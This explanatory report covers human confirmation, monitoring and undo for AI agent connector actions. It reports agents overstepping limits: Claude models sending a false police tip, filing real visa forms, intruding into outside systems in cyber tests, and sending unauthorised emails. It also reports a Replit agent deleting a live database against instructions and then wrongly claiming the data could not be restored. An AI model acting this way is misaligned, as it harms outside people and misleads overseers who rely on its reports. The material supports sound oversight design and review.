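The dialog shows the support worker which tool will run and where the ticket will go, but it hides the part of the description that contains the shopper's address. It also doesn't show that the model copied this text from a stranger's email, that contractors can read the billing team's tickets, or whether she could delete the ticket afterwards.

The assistant provider could fix some of this by showing the whole description and marking the text that came from the email. Only the tracker company knows who can read the queue, so its server would have to provide that warning. It could do this by sending the protocol's `input_required` reply with the question "Contractors can see this queue. Continue?" But a dishonest operator would leave the question out, and no dialog can show what a server will do beyond the call described in the dialog.

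If the support worker chooses "Always allow", she judges only the ticket in front of her but also approves every later one, including tickets based on emails that nobody has written yet. An automatic approval mode goes further by letting a rule or a classifier decide. A rule is predictable but crude, while a classifier can consider the tool call's arguments and the conversation. But the classifier can be wrong, and the user may never learn that there was a decision to make.

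### Fewer confirmations, better placed

People who see many confirmations may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Invariant Labs observed it among users who chose "Always Allow", but that observation doesn't show how common it is. Usage records don't show this either, because they record that someone clicked but not whether they read the dialog. Even a very high approval rate could mean only that the assistant is usually right. A better test would put known mistakes into some dialogs and count how many people approved them. The shop could run this test in a copy of its tracker.

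Asking for approval less often can help a reviewer catch more mistakes. Suppose the support worker handles 40 complaints a day and the assistant asks twice for each, once for the search and once for the ticket. She sees 80 dialogs a day, or 400 in a working week. If one in 400 proposed actions is wrong and she reads only a tenth of the dialogs properly, she will catch about one mistake every ten weeks. Now suppose the assistant asks only about tickets that contain personal data, four a day, and that half of the mistakes are among them. If she reads all four properly, she will catch about one mistake every two weeks, with a twentieth of the interruptions.

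That result depends on guesses that she would read the four dialogs and that the shop can predict where half of the mistakes will be. The other half would go through unchecked. Asking for fewer confirmations is therefore worthwhile only if the unconfirmed actions are easy to undo and someone later reviews a sample of them.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), guidance from six security agencies in five countries, supports deciding which actions need confirmation based on their risk. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its advice to require human approval "where the cost of error is high", with system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples. For the shop, that would mean requiring approval for refunds, deletions and anything that sends a customer's data to outsiders.

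Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action. InfoQ (2026) describes a controlled exercise in which a phishing attack led an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to send secret credentials outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise repeated one scenario, so it doesn't measure how often employees fall for such messages. Another confirmation dialog might not have helped, since the employee had asked for the action and would probably have confirmed it. A block on outgoing connections would have stopped the transfer whether or not anyone was deceived.

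### The false homicide tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was working through an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. One page was about the murder and had a form for tips. The model used the form to say that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no such description.

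Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was told to avoid logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only those its writer thought of. A list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have ruled out submitting the police form even if nobody had foreseen it. A person asked to approve the submission could also have stopped it, because the text was plainly false, but an automated test has nobody at the keyboard.

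The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", though by these dates it was 81 days. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent that time on a witness who didn't exist.

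The model was using a web page, not an MCP connector. The case is still relevant to connectors because it shows that an agent can send something false to a real organisation without breaking an explicit rule, and that people can take a long time to notice.

### Other cases from tests and internal use

Anthropic's October report groups the false tip with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. In the other groups, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached restricted data, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened, so readers can't use it to estimate how common such behaviour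 is.

Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026, after practice environments failed to load. An organisation testing its own connectors could make the same mistake if its test assistant switches to the live tracker when the test copy is down. Giving the assistant credentials that work only on the copy would prevent this.

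More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests. In four of them, a testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, and Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate set of tests with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Testers had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models and had asked the model to attack something, so this rate is weak evidence of how often an assistant would exceed its task in routine work such as opening tickets.

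NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a milder example from office work, Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 had in rare instances sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks. This example is the closest to what a connector could do at the shop, although it's unclear from the finding whether the emails went through one.

| Case | What the agent was allowed to do | What it did | How people found out | Could anyone undo it? |
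|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Carry out sample tasks on web pages, within stated limits | Sent an invented tip | Anthropic told the police | The police could discard the tip, and nobody had acted on it |
| Visa forms | Work in practice environments | Sent 20 incomplete applications to the real site | Anthropic notified the agency | Only the agency could remove them |
| Restricted data | Use the internet for its task | Read data behind a token or a fee | Mostly through Anthropic's review of transcripts | Anthropic could delete copies, but not the access |
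| Four cybersecurity tests | Attack what the testers called a simulation | Entered real organisations' systems | Two searches of old transcripts | Owners could repair systems, but not reverse the intrusion |
| AISI tests | Attack a simulated network, with internet access | Affected real people and organisations | AISI's testing | Testers could reset the network, but not the effects on outsiders |
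| Unauthorised emails | Complete assigned tasks | Sent emails without permission | Anthropic's testing and internal use | A sender can rarely recall an email |

None of these accounts attributes the action to an MCP connector. They are still relevant because connectors delegate access in much the same way, and the accounts are evidence of what agents do with delegated access and how people find out.

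Most of the behaviour in the October report fits a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An assistant with several connectors has many ways to do this. If the tracker rejected the ticket because the support worker lacked permission to create it, the model might email the complaint to the whole billing team instead. Each connector's log would look normal, with one rejected call in the tracker and one sent email. The shop could look for this by flagging any rejected call that the assistant follows with a successful call to a different connector.

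### A customer's deleted database

Ordinary customers have had similar trouble. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the software platform Replit. By his public account, the agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent had the access it needed to delete the database, so his instruction was the only safeguard.

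Lemkin discovered the loss himself while working with the agent, and its answers to his questions confirmed what it had done. He was able to restore the data, although the agent had told him he couldn't. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. The agent worked inside Replit's own platform, not through an MCP connector.

This damage could be undone only because the platform kept an earlier copy that the agent had not destroyed. The agent's statement about recovery was wrong, so after a harmful action the shop should check the service's backups before believing an assistant that says the data can't be recovered.

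### What undoing an action involves

Undoing a change to a record doesn't always reverse its effects. The tracker company could restore a deleted ticket in seconds. It could also delete the ticket containing the shopper's address, but contractors might already have read the address. Refunds fall between these two cases because the shop can ask for the money back, but the shopper may refuse.

Connector makers can design tools so that actions are easier to undo or to stop before they take effect. A tool can save an email as a draft for a person to send, and a deletion tool can put tickets in a recycle bin for 30 days. A payment tool can wait an hour before releasing a refund, so that someone has time to cancel it. Similarly, Anthropic says that when Claude Tag uses an employee's own connectors in a shared Slack channel, it sometimes asks the employee to review a result before posting it.

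Such delays help only if someone reviews the action before it happens. If the support worker always sends the model's email drafts without reading them, those emails are no safer than ones the model sends itself.

### Prevention, live alerts and later review

The cases show three chances to deal with an unwanted action, each with different costs.

| | Prevention | Live alert | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|
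| When it works | Before the model can try the action | As the model tries it, or soon afterwards | Days to months later |
| Anthropic's example | Switching off live internet access in all internal evaluations | A classifier that can stop a tool call | A search of 481 million transcripts |
| Main weakness | It also stops legitimate work | It misses actions that nobody designed it to catch | The action has already happened |

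Prevention is the only safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising bad behaviour. Anthropic's ban on live internet access was effective, but it also blocked tests that used real websites on purpose. A business faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If a shop blocks the refund tool, the model can't make a wrong refund, but staff have to make every correct one by hand.

A live check can allow more work to continue. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking first matters because an alert sent after an email has gone out is too late to stop it. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report. This is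 encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic already knew about those cases and new ones may look different.

A later review can find incidents that everyone missed at the time, but only if it searches the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. That scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and then found a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A search for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

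CyberScoop reports that two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents also hadn't noticed the intrusions before they were contacted as a result of Anthropic's review. A connector maker would probably find an assistant's overreach even harder to spot, because the calls would arrive with a valid token from a known customer.

Anthropic could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. A six-month retention period would have been too short, as with the shopper's complaint.

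### Delegating in steps

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the NSA (2026) announced on 30 April 2026, recommends giving AI agents more independence in phases. An organisation should start with limited access and a restricted set of actions, then use continuous evaluation to decide when to allow more and to take access away after failures. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guidance, mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry.

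For the shop, an invented plan along these lines might be:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search emails and tickets | Staff find that it returns the right messages |
| 2 | Draft tickets for a person to submit | Staff rarely need to correct a draft |
| 3 | Create tickets alone, but ask if they contain personal data | Samples of the unconfirmed tickets show few mistakes |
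| 4 | Propose refunds, each of which a person approves | The shop keeps this approval permanently |

The guidance sets no numerical thresholds for phased deployment, so the shop would have to decide how many drafts to check and how many errors to accept. If staff check 50 drafts and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be around 6% because the sample is small.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say people should be able to watch and interrupt an agent as it works, approve important decisions, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. In uncertain situations, they say, an agent should by default stop and refer the matter to a person, which is the opposite of the persistence that Anthropic found. They also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and prioritizing reviews of cases in which a person refused an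 action.

Several of the guidance's technical recommendations are directly relevant to connectors. Organisations should restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and agents should not be able to change their own permissions. The service should check permission at each call, because a decision made at start-up can be out of date by the time an agent relies on it. Agents also shouldn't have write access to logs. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an employee asks an agent to install a security update and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the update and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both.

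The guidance suggests requiring several agents to agree before an action with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agreement offers less protection if the agents run on the same model or read the same misleading email, since they may all make the same mistake.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended starting with lower-risk uses and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions.

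The April guidance likewise restricts organisations to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this could rule out the support worker's request, because her mailbox contains customers' names, addresses and complaints. A shop that uses the connector anyway accepts more risk than the agencies advise. It can reduce that risk by giving the assistant a separate mailbox that receives only billing complaints, and by keeping contractors out of the queue where the tickets arrive.
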